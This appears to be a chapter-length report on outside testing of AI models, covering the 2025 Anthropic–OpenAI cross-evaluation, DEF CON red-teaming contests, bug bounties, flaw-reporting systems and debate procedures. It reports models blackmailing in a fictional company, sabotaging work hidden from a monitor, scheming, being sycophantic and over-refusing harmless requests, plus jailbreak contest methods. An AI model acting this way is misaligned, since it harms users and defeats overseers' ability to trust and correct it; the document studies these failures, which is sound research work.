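Anthropic and OpenAI had a different reason to cooperate. Each had built safety tests around its own models and might have overlooked problems that the other had learned to look for. In June and early July 2025, each ran some of its in-house tests on the other's public models. Anthropic published its results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

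Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length first. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Both used the ordinary interface for software developers, and each relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the other's tests. This was much less access than AISI had received. Anthropic, for example, couldn't use any test that required seeing a model's private reasoning.

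For its main test, Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in thousands of simulated conversations, many set in a fictional job or crisis. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model graded these conversations, usually with no indication of which model it was grading. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", meaning severely prone to acting against its developers' intentions. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful tasks, such as planning an attack, when their instructions encouraged cooperation, and a direct request was usually enough.

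Anthropic rated o3 at least as well behaved as its own best models on most of these tests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, which GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did especially often.

The numbers need more caution than the general impressions, for reasons that the companies themselves give.

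| Tester | Subject of the test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did so markedly in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The scenarios were extreme cases |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional company | o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic altered the scenario for these two models, so their figures don't compare with the others' |
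| Anthropic | Sabotage hidden from a monitor | Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's | Anthropic's setup discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models declined up to 70% | All the models do very well on such questions when they can search |
| OpenAI | Resistance to jailbreaks, on 60 questions in about 20 variations each | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Most of the gap came from errors by the automated grader |
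| OpenAI | Scheming, such as lying about a task, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each | Almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller models |

The refusals make it hard to say which company came out ahead. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the rest right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Both are right half the time when they answer, but the first gives 35 fewer wrong answers and 35 fewer right ones. These figures are invented, but in one of its tests OpenAI found that o3 and the two Claude models had roughly equal ratios of right to wrong answers.

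OpenAI noted that so many refusals limit a model's usefulness, which is also a defence of its own choice. But its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought the right balance probably lay between the two companies' models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, a report on the news site iAfrica.

A company that tests a rival's model also faces distortions that don't arise with its own. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its software for Claude. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference in the sabotage test to their setup, which made OpenAI's models less capable and so made them look safer.

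OpenAI's tests had a similar bias in some places and the opposite bias in others. For a test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that its red teamers had found made particular OpenAI models fail. Both Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had searched for conversations that would make Claude fail. The jailbreak grader tended to mark a model down for redirecting a request tactfully instead of flatly refusing, which lowered Claude's scores more often. Because these errors run in both directions, no simple correction would produce a fair ranking, and neither company claimed to have one.

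The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was more useful for checking the tests than for fixing the models. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, but that it valued the scenarios on less familiar subjects, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic learned where its own tools needed work. When the reports came out, both companies pointed to newer models that did better on misuse and sycophancy. Neither said that the other's tests had led to a particular fix, so on this evidence AISI's project did much more to get problems fixed.

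Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. They thought releasing the tests publicly would reach more developers. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but wanted more standardised software and thought CAISI and AISI could help provide it.

### Whether the companies have done it again

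Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published a second set of results. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had held talks early in the year on a legally binding contract to test each other's AI. A person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had concluded the contract before OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems in July, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, an account of the story by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Both companies declined to comment. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as still under way.

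Under the proposed terms, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. The 2025 exercise suggests why they wanted that promise in a contract. Shortly after those tests, according to the iAfrica report, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had violated Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Rivals have reason to study each other's models, and it can be hard to tell a safety test from market research.

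A contract would make access more dependable, but testing under this one would have come too late to influence a launch. The contract excluded the companies' unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Elon Musk, who runs the competing developer SpaceXAI, proposed in September 2026 that laboratories review one another's models before release. Reviewers could then warn of problems before launch, and they would also see a competitor's product early.

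Competition law may be another obstacle. SBS reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that cooperation between leading AI companies could violate it. In September 2026, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action after he called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development and other executives expressed support. The suit gives company lawyers a reason to be careful about shared testing too, although it does not concern testing.

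### Who controls access and announcements

The government institutes also depend on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI calls its work with them voluntary, so it could presumably offer less access next time without breaking a law. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between outside evaluators and AI companies as lopsided in the absence of uniform rules. An institute that publishes a harsh report may worry about losing future access, even if no company has threatened to withdraw it.

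Governments have their own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presents the work as part of a task from President Trump, who wanted CAISI to collaborate with American developers and protect the private sector from security risks. OpenAI campaigns for a stronger CAISI and, in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, cites the testing partnerships as proof that its approach works. An official might reasonably favour both safer models and a successful national industry, but the two aims conflict when a test result would embarrass a leading company.

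The companies also largely decided how the public learned about the 2025 projects. NIST's announcement confirms that CAISI helped to find security problems, but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also refers readers to those posts. AISI's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger therefore appears in OpenAI's post but not in AISI's. Even a small factual disagreement is hard for outsiders to settle. OpenAI writes that CAISI first thought the two vulnerabilities were unexploitable, whereas CyberScoop attributes the mistake to OpenAI's engineers. CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's post and probably misread it, but neither institute's statement is detailed enough to confirm this.

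There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential, especially when it involves biological weapons. The institutes could still have published their own assessments with the attacks left out, as they did in their technical report on o1. The dispute over who decides what to leave out has continued. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, although Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions.

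The rivals gave each other more freedom. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but each published its own report. Anthropic's report includes examples of OpenAI's models assisting with drug production and biological weapons, which is more damaging detail than either government institute gave in its public statement. Anthropic risked less by publishing this, because it didn't depend on OpenAI for its main work and the models were already on the market. OpenAI could also publish equally awkward findings about Claude, and did so on the same day.

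## Public contests and uninvited testers

The government institutes and Anthropic tested OpenAI's models by agreement with OpenAI. Members of the public usually have no such agreement, but they can enter a contest, where organisers have arranged access and often offer prizes, or, without asking anyone, test a product that is already on sale.

### The DEF CON contest of 2023

In 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacking convention held in Las Vegas every August. The White House post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public event of its kind. Eight developers supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*).

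The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants over two and a half days, including 220 students whom SeedAI flew in from 18 states. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 challenges. The organisers wrote the challenges in advance and linked them to a White House statement of principles on AI. In one, contestants had to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others involved false claims about the law, biased statements or bad advice about passwords.

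Contestants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading and earned points if the graders accepted it. The graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%, although the organisers' slides give the rate as 45%. The winner had 510 points from 21 accepted submissions, and each of the top three received a graphics card worth $4,500.

The organisers published a fuller analysis in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its summary. The most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary skilled use of a chatbot. People often give a chatbot their opinions and personal details, so an innocent user may lead it towards the answer they want to hear. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched their tone without pushing them further.

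These findings describe language models in general, because the data did not show which company's model had produced each answer. Ranking the companies would have been unfair anyway, because some had supplied research models with little safety training and others whole systems with extra filters. The authors included people from Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models, but said they had worked independently.

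AI Village, one of the organisers, wrote in *Generative Red Team 3*, its announcement of a later event, that the 2023 format didn't uncover unknown flaws or show how to improve the models. This is less surprising given that one challenge awarded points for repeating a known attack.

### What points and prizes reward

A contestant who wanted to try all 21 challenges had less than two and a half minutes for each. This favours failures that a tester can produce, and a judge can recognise, quickly. The number of conversations on each challenge is consistent with this.

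| Challenge | Conversations | What the contestant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | The number |
| Get some maths wrong | 1,668 | One wrong answer |
| Invent a place | 1,069 | A claim that a made-up landmark exists |
| Do something harmful only in a language other than English | 414 | Different behaviour in two languages |
| Give false information about citizens' rights | 275 | An error that could affect what someone does |
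| Overcorrect for a minority group | 191 | Inconsistent answers about two groups |

Other factors, such as the order of the list or the points on offer, may also have mattered. Still, although an error about how to vote probably does more harm than an invented island, the challenge on citizens' rights drew only about a quarter as many conversations.

Large totals can also be misleading. In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or about 3.4%. The contest had 44 target behaviours, which makes 968 pairs of model and behaviour and an average of about 64 successes per pair. Repeated successes help show how easily a model fails, but many may have the same cause. Gray Swan hid the models' names during the contest, so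 contestants couldn't concentrate on a famous company.

At AI Village's second DEF CON event, in 2024, 495 participants tested a single model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. They had to show that OLMo behaved differently from what people would expect from its model card, the document that sets out its uses and limits. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, many of whom work for the Allen Institute, describe the event in *To Err is AI* (2024). The judges, who included the developer's own staff, considered whether each reported flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. Volunteers helped participants argue their case.

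A single bad answer rarely contradicts a model card. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, one of the winners, describes a claim in the card that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One failure in 20 questions is consistent with that claim. Five failures would be much stronger evidence against it, because a model that refused 95% of such questions would fail at least five times in 20 only about 0.3% of the time. This holds only if the tester reports every refusal, which the judges could check because the event's software recorded every prompt and answer.

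Many participants began with single prompts that got past the safeguards, but the judges did not accept these as evidence of a flaw. To keep people interested, the judges added a $50 payment for a good single example, alongside $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks to collect the $50. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying for individual jailbreaks.

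Paying for every small finding can draw testers away from systematic work. Suppose a jailbreak takes ten minutes and always earns $50, while a systematic report takes five hours and has an even chance of earning $500. Jailbreaks then pay $300 an hour, and the report pays $50 an hour on average. If the organisers paid for only three small findings per person, beginners could still earn something, but after half an hour the systematic report would be the only paid work left. McGregor and colleagues recommend a limit of this kind. They would keep the small payments because they think one security engineer would have given up without them. He went on to prove two systematic flaws and earned $2,350 in all.

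Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission by looking for gaps in the model card. The card didn't say whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice, and he documented that it gave false legal information. The judges thought his first eight prompts were too few and asked for 20. The developer then added a warning about professional advice to the model card, which left the model itself unchanged. The judges also learned of jailbreaks they hadn't known about and found the safety filter more permissive than they had expected.

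The judging took a lot of work, and McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review. On the second day, the judges began requiring submissions in English because they had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. That is a loss, since knowledge of other languages is one of the main things outsiders can offer. AI Village also concluded that the evaluations behind a model card can be wrong. For its third event, it planned to pay people for finding mistakes in the evaluations.

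Contests still have a clear advantage, because attackers who want to win adapt to whatever defence they meet. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 well-known defences with attacks tailored to each and broke all of them fully or substantially. This suggests that people who test their own safeguards often overrate them.

### A contest as the first stage of a public programme

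Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, want governments to organise public red teaming in cooperation with developers. They describe three trials from late 2024. Humane Intelligence, where several of the authors work, helped run all three.

In the first, Humane Intelligence worked with ARIA, a testing programme at the US standards institute NIST. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 enrolled. Working online in September and October, they tried to make three language models give harmful food advice as a meal planner, produce factual errors or nonsensical plans as a travel guide, or reveal spoilers as a film and television guide. Like the 2023 DEF CON contest, this was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which people score by completing set challenges.

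The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to CAMLIS, a security conference, for three days in October. Four owners of AI models had applied to have their office software tested. Two teams tried to cause failures in six categories of risk taken from a NIST framework, and also had to assess whether the framework was useful for red teaming.

Points would reward that kind of judgement poorly, so it made sense to ask for it separately. But the organisers still chose the testers by score, so a careful person who had found one serious problem in the meal planner could have lost her place to someone good at extracting spoilers.

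The third trial, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested for bias across nine countries and languages. It took place partly online and partly in person and produced data for new automated tests.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public red teaming produces meaningful results and that most countries developing AI could use it, but they give little evidence for this. Testers succeeded if they produced an outcome that the scenario or risk category ruled out, but the paper doesn't explain how judges handled borderline cases or report the number of successes in any trial. The evidence on recruitment is better, since hundreds of people signed up to test a meal planner.

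### Testing what someone else has built

In all these exercises, the public tested models that developers had already built. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They object that such events let people evaluate a finished system but give them no direct influence on one still in development. They compare this to reporting a post on social media, where a button turns a person's complaint into a category chosen by the company. Most of the 2023 DEF CON challenges also specified the harm in advance.

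An organiser whom Singh and colleagues call Samantha replied that the public doesn't need to be involved in the details of design, because people "just want to be protected". The researchers also expect many developers to answer that a model is never really finished, and that public input helps to train the next one. Other organisers value the events as education. One said that people who had made a model say whatever they liked might then decide not to trust it. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the 2023 organisers, argues in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that the public brings a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional red team.

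The educational argument is fairly convincing, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about influence. The argument about the next model would resolve it if developers showed what they had changed, but they usually disclose little about this. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* makes the same complaint about a contest run by OpenAI. One student at DEF CON worried that the companies were "just harvesting data". Participants in the OLMo event could see more results from their work, because the model card changed within two days, but the developer had decided what the model was for before they arrived.

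### Prizes and bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report flaws to a company, while a contest usually pays whoever scores highest by a deadline. At DEF CON in 2023, someone who found one very serious flaw and nothing else would not have won the prize, a graphics card. A bounty could pay her for that flaw even if she spent three weeks on it.

The company has more control over a bounty, however. It decides which flaws qualify, how much to pay for them and whether a report is valid, and it saves money when it rejects one. The public may also learn less. The organisers of the 2023 contest released its conversations as a dataset. In their 2026 paper on the reporting system FLARE-AI, however, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Secrecy is often justified until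 a flaw is fixed, but a rival whose system has the same flaw may not hear about it.

Bounty platforms have a partial solution to mass-produced reports. Bugcrowd, which handled submissions at the OLMo event, normally decides which programmes people can join based on their record. McGregor and colleagues wanted this kind of filter because some reports made claims that the submitted data didn't support. A filter would save judges time but make it harder for a newcomer with one good finding to have it considered.

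Bounties improved relations between companies and hackers. Singh and colleagues recount that companies and government agencies were once far more likely to threaten hackers than to pay them. They also describe bounty work as gig work, in which companies get labour without offering job security.

### Testers nobody invited

A researcher who tests a public product on her own initiative is a third party in the strict sense. She chooses her own scope and doesn't have to please a client or a contest judge. But she normally needs an account, which requires her to accept the company's terms of service.

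In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had already closed some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and researchers also feared lawsuits. Companies offered access programmes for researchers but chose who got in. Longpre's group had the strong impression that it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

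In 2022, the US Department of Justice advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But companies can still sue researchers, and much AI testing concerns bias or harmful advice rather than computer security. According to Singh and colleagues, US law in 2025 still didn't protect good-faith testing for flaws in AI models.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked companies for a "safe harbour" made up of two commitments. The legal commitment would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The technical commitment, which would protect their accounts, is harder to arrange because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts.

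They suggest two ways to distinguish them. A university or non-profit could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it suspends. Vetting would let researchers finish their studies without interruption, but it might exclude unaffiliated hobbyists. Hobbyists could appeal, but only after losing access. Vetting and appeals would probably work best together.

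### How a report would reach the developer

A tester with a safe harbour would still need somewhere to send her findings. Suppose a customer discovers that the pharmacy assistant will describe forgery in a novel, and that two other companies' models will do the same. She has to find three reporting channels, and a developer may have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. The questions on the forms also differ, and the forms that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

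They built FLARE-AI so that she could write one report for everyone concerned. The report would travel as follows.

1. The customer answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs her to the appropriate authorities and stops, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
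2. She describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, and the form shows up to 30 depending on her answers. Developers particularly want to know which version of a model she used and through which product, since they may not be able to reproduce the flaw otherwise.
3. The form suggests recipients. Besides the three developers, these might include a public database of AI incidents or CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws.
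4. She downloads the report or sends it to the recipients she has chosen. FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy.
5. Each developer tries to reproduce the flaw, judges how serious it is and decides whether to fix it.

A tester who wants to publish can follow the usual practice in computer security of warning the companies first and giving them time to fix the flaw. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that to decide what to fix first, they need to know whether the person who found a flaw has published it or soon will. Of the 12 reporting systems in the comparison, only Google's and CERT's included that question.

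FLARE-AI can't make a developer reply to a report or fix a flaw. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. A shared system may also help attackers if someone leaks a report before every affected company has fixed the flaw.

Companies have made it easier to report flaws since the call for a safe harbour. Anthropic expanded its bug bounty for model safety in August 2024. By 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had forms for reporting vulnerabilities that allowed some public disclosure, and Anthropic's accepted anonymous reports. Staff from all three companies advised on FLARE-AI. But a form doesn't by itself stop a company from closing the account of someone who uses it, and Longpre, Zhu and colleagues still described safe harbour protections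 as essential in 2026.

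## Debate, structured controversy and moot courts

A developer that receives a report of a flaw may disagree with the tester about how much the flaw matters. A reporting form gets the evidence to the right people but provides no procedure for arguing about it. Schools and universities have several procedures for arguing about questions with no agreed answer, and psychologists have compared some of them. Some procedures reward a team for beating the other side, while others require the two sides to write an answer together.

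### Competitive debate

In competitive debate, an organiser sets a motion, such as "this safeguard is good enough for release", and assigns one team to support it and another to oppose it, regardless of the debaters' own opinions. Formats differ, but a common one has four parts.

1. Each team gives constructive speeches, which set out its case and the evidence for it.
2. After a constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker, who has to answer.
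3. Each team gives rebuttal speeches, in which it answers the other side's arguments and usually may not introduce new ones.
4. A judge chooses the winner and often explains the choice.

*Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) defines the judge's task as deciding who presented their position best. A team can therefore win with a false position if its opponents argue badly. This does little harm in a school, where the purpose is to teach people to argue, but a company that made release decisions this way could ship a dangerous product because its engineers were good speakers.

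Debaters also have no reason to volunteer facts that hurt their own side. Cross-examination can bring such facts out, but only if the opponent knows what to ask. Outside testers are at a disadvantage because they often don't know what the developer's own tests found. One clear advantage of debate for testing is that an opponent wants to refute every claim.

### Structured academic controversy

David Johnson and Roger Johnson, education researchers at the University of Minnesota, spent decades studying an alternative called structured academic controversy or constructive controversy. The teacher puts students in groups of four, splits each group into two pairs and gives the whole group a shared task, such as a report. Johnson and colleagues use the example of whether civil disobedience is constructive or destructive in a democracy. The students follow five steps.

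1. Each pair researches its assigned position and prepares the best case for it.
2. Each pair presents its case while the other pair listens, takes notes and asks about anything unclear.
3. The pairs argue freely. They ask for evidence, attack weak reasoning and defend their own position.
4. The pairs swap sides, and each presents the best case it can for the position it has just been attacking.
5. All four students stop arguing for a side and write a joint conclusion that uses the best evidence from both.

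The first three steps resemble a debate, but the last two change what students gain by arguing well. A pair that hides a fact in step three must either write the report without it or explain in step five where it came from.

How the teacher words the fourth step may matter. In *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, Catapano and colleagues report three experiments with 2,734 participants in all. People who came up with arguments for a view they opposed became less open to it if they also took the perspective of someone who held it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, Catapano says that thinking of the arguments alone was "quite effective". This suggests asking a developer's engineers for the best case against their safeguard without asking them to imagine being the outside tester.

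The procedure is fairly quick. In *Applying constructive controversy*, Vollmer, Gockel and Manser (2025) ran it with 29 student teams in 85 minutes, including ten minutes for the joint conclusion. The teams had to decide whether to trust employees to manage their own working hours or make them use a time clock. Participants who thought their team had argued constructively also said they had learned more, and the link was stronger among people who normally avoid conflict. Vollmer and colleagues suggest this is because the instructions left such people no way to stay out of the argument.

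That could help the junior red teamers in Ren and colleagues' interviews, who faced more senior engineers and had reasons to keep quiet. But all 29 teams used the procedure, so the study can't show that it worked better than an ordinary discussion. The ratings of learning also came from the participants themselves.

### How controversy compares with debate and with agreement

Johnson and colleagues provide the comparison that Vollmer's study lacks. Their meta-analysis averages the results of earlier experiments, some of which compared controversy with debate. Others compared it with what Johnson and colleagues call concurrence-seeking, in which students avoid disagreement and compromise quickly.

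The results below are effect sizes, and all of them favour controversy. An effect size of 0.40 means that the average student in one group scored 0.40 standard deviations above the average student in the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, that student would score higher than about 66% of the other group.

| Outcome | Advantage over debate | Advantage over quick agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.40 (6 studies) | 0.68 (15 studies) |
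| Level of reasoning | 1.35 (1 study) | 0.62 (2 studies) |
| Understanding the other side's view | 0.22 (2 studies) | 0.91 (9 studies) |
| Motivation to learn more | 0.45 (5 studies) | 0.75 (12 studies) |
| Liking for the other participants | 0.72 (6 studies) | 0.24 (8 studies) |

The largest number in the table comes from a single study and deserves little weight. The 0.40 for achievement is also uncertain, because the six results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.43. If they were a random sample of such studies, a rough 95% interval for the true average would be about -0.05 to 0.85. The same calculation for quick agreement gives roughly 0.45 to 0.91, so the evidence against quick agreement is much stronger than the evidence against debate.

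Subtracting one achievement figure from the other suggests that debate itself beats quick agreement by about 0.28. This is only a hint, because the two figures come from different sets of studies. Still, a tester and a developer who settle their differences politely in a short meeting might do better with even an openly competitive argument.

The results also call for caution because the Johnsons promoted the method and ran many of the experiments themselves. The participants were mostly students, and in one of the early studies, *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981), they were sixth-graders, aged about 11 or 12. The procedure also ends with a test on both positions. A study that measured achievement this way would favour students who had argued both sides over debaters who had prepared only one. A red team needs to find flaws and judge them correctly, which these studies didn't measure.

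The method also depends on the participants' incentives. Johnson and colleagues found that people who argue in a cooperative setting listen with more open minds and make more use of each other's information, while people in a competitive setting tend to reject both the argument and the person making it. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch date is in a competitive setting, even in a meeting described as a joint inquiry. Participants must also be able to criticise an idea without implying that its author is incompetent.

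### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Debate and structured controversy both ask people to defend positions they may not hold. So does the role of devil's advocate, in which one member of a group argues against whatever the group prefers. The Catholic Church created the original post in 1587, and its holder argued against proposed saints. A company does something similar when it tells two of its engineers to attack a colleague's filter.

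In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees. One of the experimenters describes this study, and an earlier one that began in 1998, in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the earlier study, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award for an injury. The experimenters chose a case in which everyone would favour a low sum, and they scripted the messages that each participant received from the others. In some groups, one of these scripted members argued for a high sum. Participants believed either that this was her real opinion or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, but her arguments were the same either way. When participants wrote down their thoughts afterwards, those who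 had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly found more reasons for what they already believed.

The 2001 experiment used a management problem, eight rounds of discussion and three kinds of devil's advocate. In the first version, the group didn't know the advocate's real opinion. In the second, they knew that she disagreed with the position she was arguing, and in the third, they knew that she agreed with it but had been told to argue it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than groups with any of the three advocates, including the one who believed her own argument.

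*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from a less artificial setting. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, groups of three whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's advocate.

A devil's advocate may still be better than no critic at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy and on dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative. In that review, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. This is compatible with the later experiments, because Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth and colleagues compared a devil's advocate with a sincere opponent. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a group can produce few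 new ideas and still avoid a bad decision.

The 2018 article applies the criticism to red teaming itself. It describes a proposal by Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie for competing red teams as a "pumped-up version of devil's advocate" and doubts that role-playing can replace conviction. That doubt goes too far for attacks on AI systems. If the novel trick works on the pharmacy assistant seven times in ten, it works whether or not the tester thinks the assistant is dangerous, and the engineers can try it for themselves.

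A critic's sincerity matters more when people have to interpret the attack. If an assigned critic calls a flaw serious, an engineer can tell herself that the critic is paid to say so. She would find it harder to dismiss a pharmacist who has seen forged prescriptions and thinks the release should be delayed. There is a case for inviting outsiders who already have doubts when deciding how severe a flaw is and whether to release the product, even if their arguments are no better than an employee's.

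A developer that can't find a sincere critic could ask an assigned one to do more work. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm whose staff choose a stock, then spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong and have to answer questions about what they've written. She thinks this comes close to real dissent, although she is describing one firm's habit and not an experiment.

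### Moot court as a rehearsal

A moot court is a practice hearing for lawyers and law students. The people playing the judges interrupt the lawyer, attack her reasoning and ask about the weakest part of her case. They are usually there to help her, even though they sound hostile, and she loses nothing by giving a terrible answer.

Skilled practice judges are expensive. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) notes that rich clients can hire former judges, while the American civil rights lawyer Dale Ho rehearsed in front of a mirror with questions on index cards. The paper tests whether AI models can question lawyers more as real judges would. The models received the facts of a US Supreme Court case and part of the hearing, then had to produce a named justice's next remark. The test set covered 62 cases from the first half of 2024.

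There is no single correct question for a judge to ask, so Zhang and colleagues tested realism and usefulness separately. For realism, they asked people to compare the simulated remarks with real ones. They also wrote provocations that no real judge would let pass. In one, the lawyer conceded her own case and began arguing for the other side, which a sycophantic model might not challenge.

Because a realistic question can still be poor practice, Zhang and colleagues also assessed four other qualities: whether the questions covered the legal issues raised in the real hearing, whether they varied in type, whether the simulated judge detected bad logic, and whether the tone was adversarial enough. The planted errors included confusing correlation with causation and misquoting a justice.

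People often found the simulated questions realistic, and the models raised most of the important legal issues. But the questions varied too little in type, and the models were sycophantic. Zhang and colleagues point out that a simpler evaluation would have missed both problems. The researchers generated 27 questions per opening statement, three from each of the nine justices, and counted a legal issue as raised if any of those questions touched it. A lawyer who practised with only a few of the questions would probably meet fewer of the issues.

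An internal red team that prepares a system for outside testing does much the same job as the practice bench. It can try the attacks outsiders are likely to use while the results are still private and the engineers have time to respond. It can also fail in the same ways. It may test too little variety, such as by trying 200 versions of the novel trick, or it may accept "no customer would do that" as an answer, like the model that lets a lawyer switch sides.

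Zhang and colleagues could compare the practice questions with a transcript of the real hearing, and a developer could likewise compare its internal findings with those of an outside test. If the outsiders report 15 flaws and the internal team had already found 12 of them, internal testing covered 80% of what the outsiders found. That figure measures only how well the internal team anticipated this group of testers. It is also of little use if the outsiders started from the internal team's list, for the same reason that sharing the list spoils an estimate of hidden flaws.

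A lawyer can't change the facts of her case after a bad moot court, so she works on her answer, whereas engineers can change the system after a bad internal test. If they use internal testing only to prepare an explanation of why the filter is adequate, the outside testers will face the same filter and a better explanation. A developer that wants to avoid this could require the internal team to record, for each flaw it found, whether the engineers changed the product or only the explanation.

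### Two AI models before a weaker judge

Human judges may struggle to follow an argument about a system that knows more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate for this situation, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

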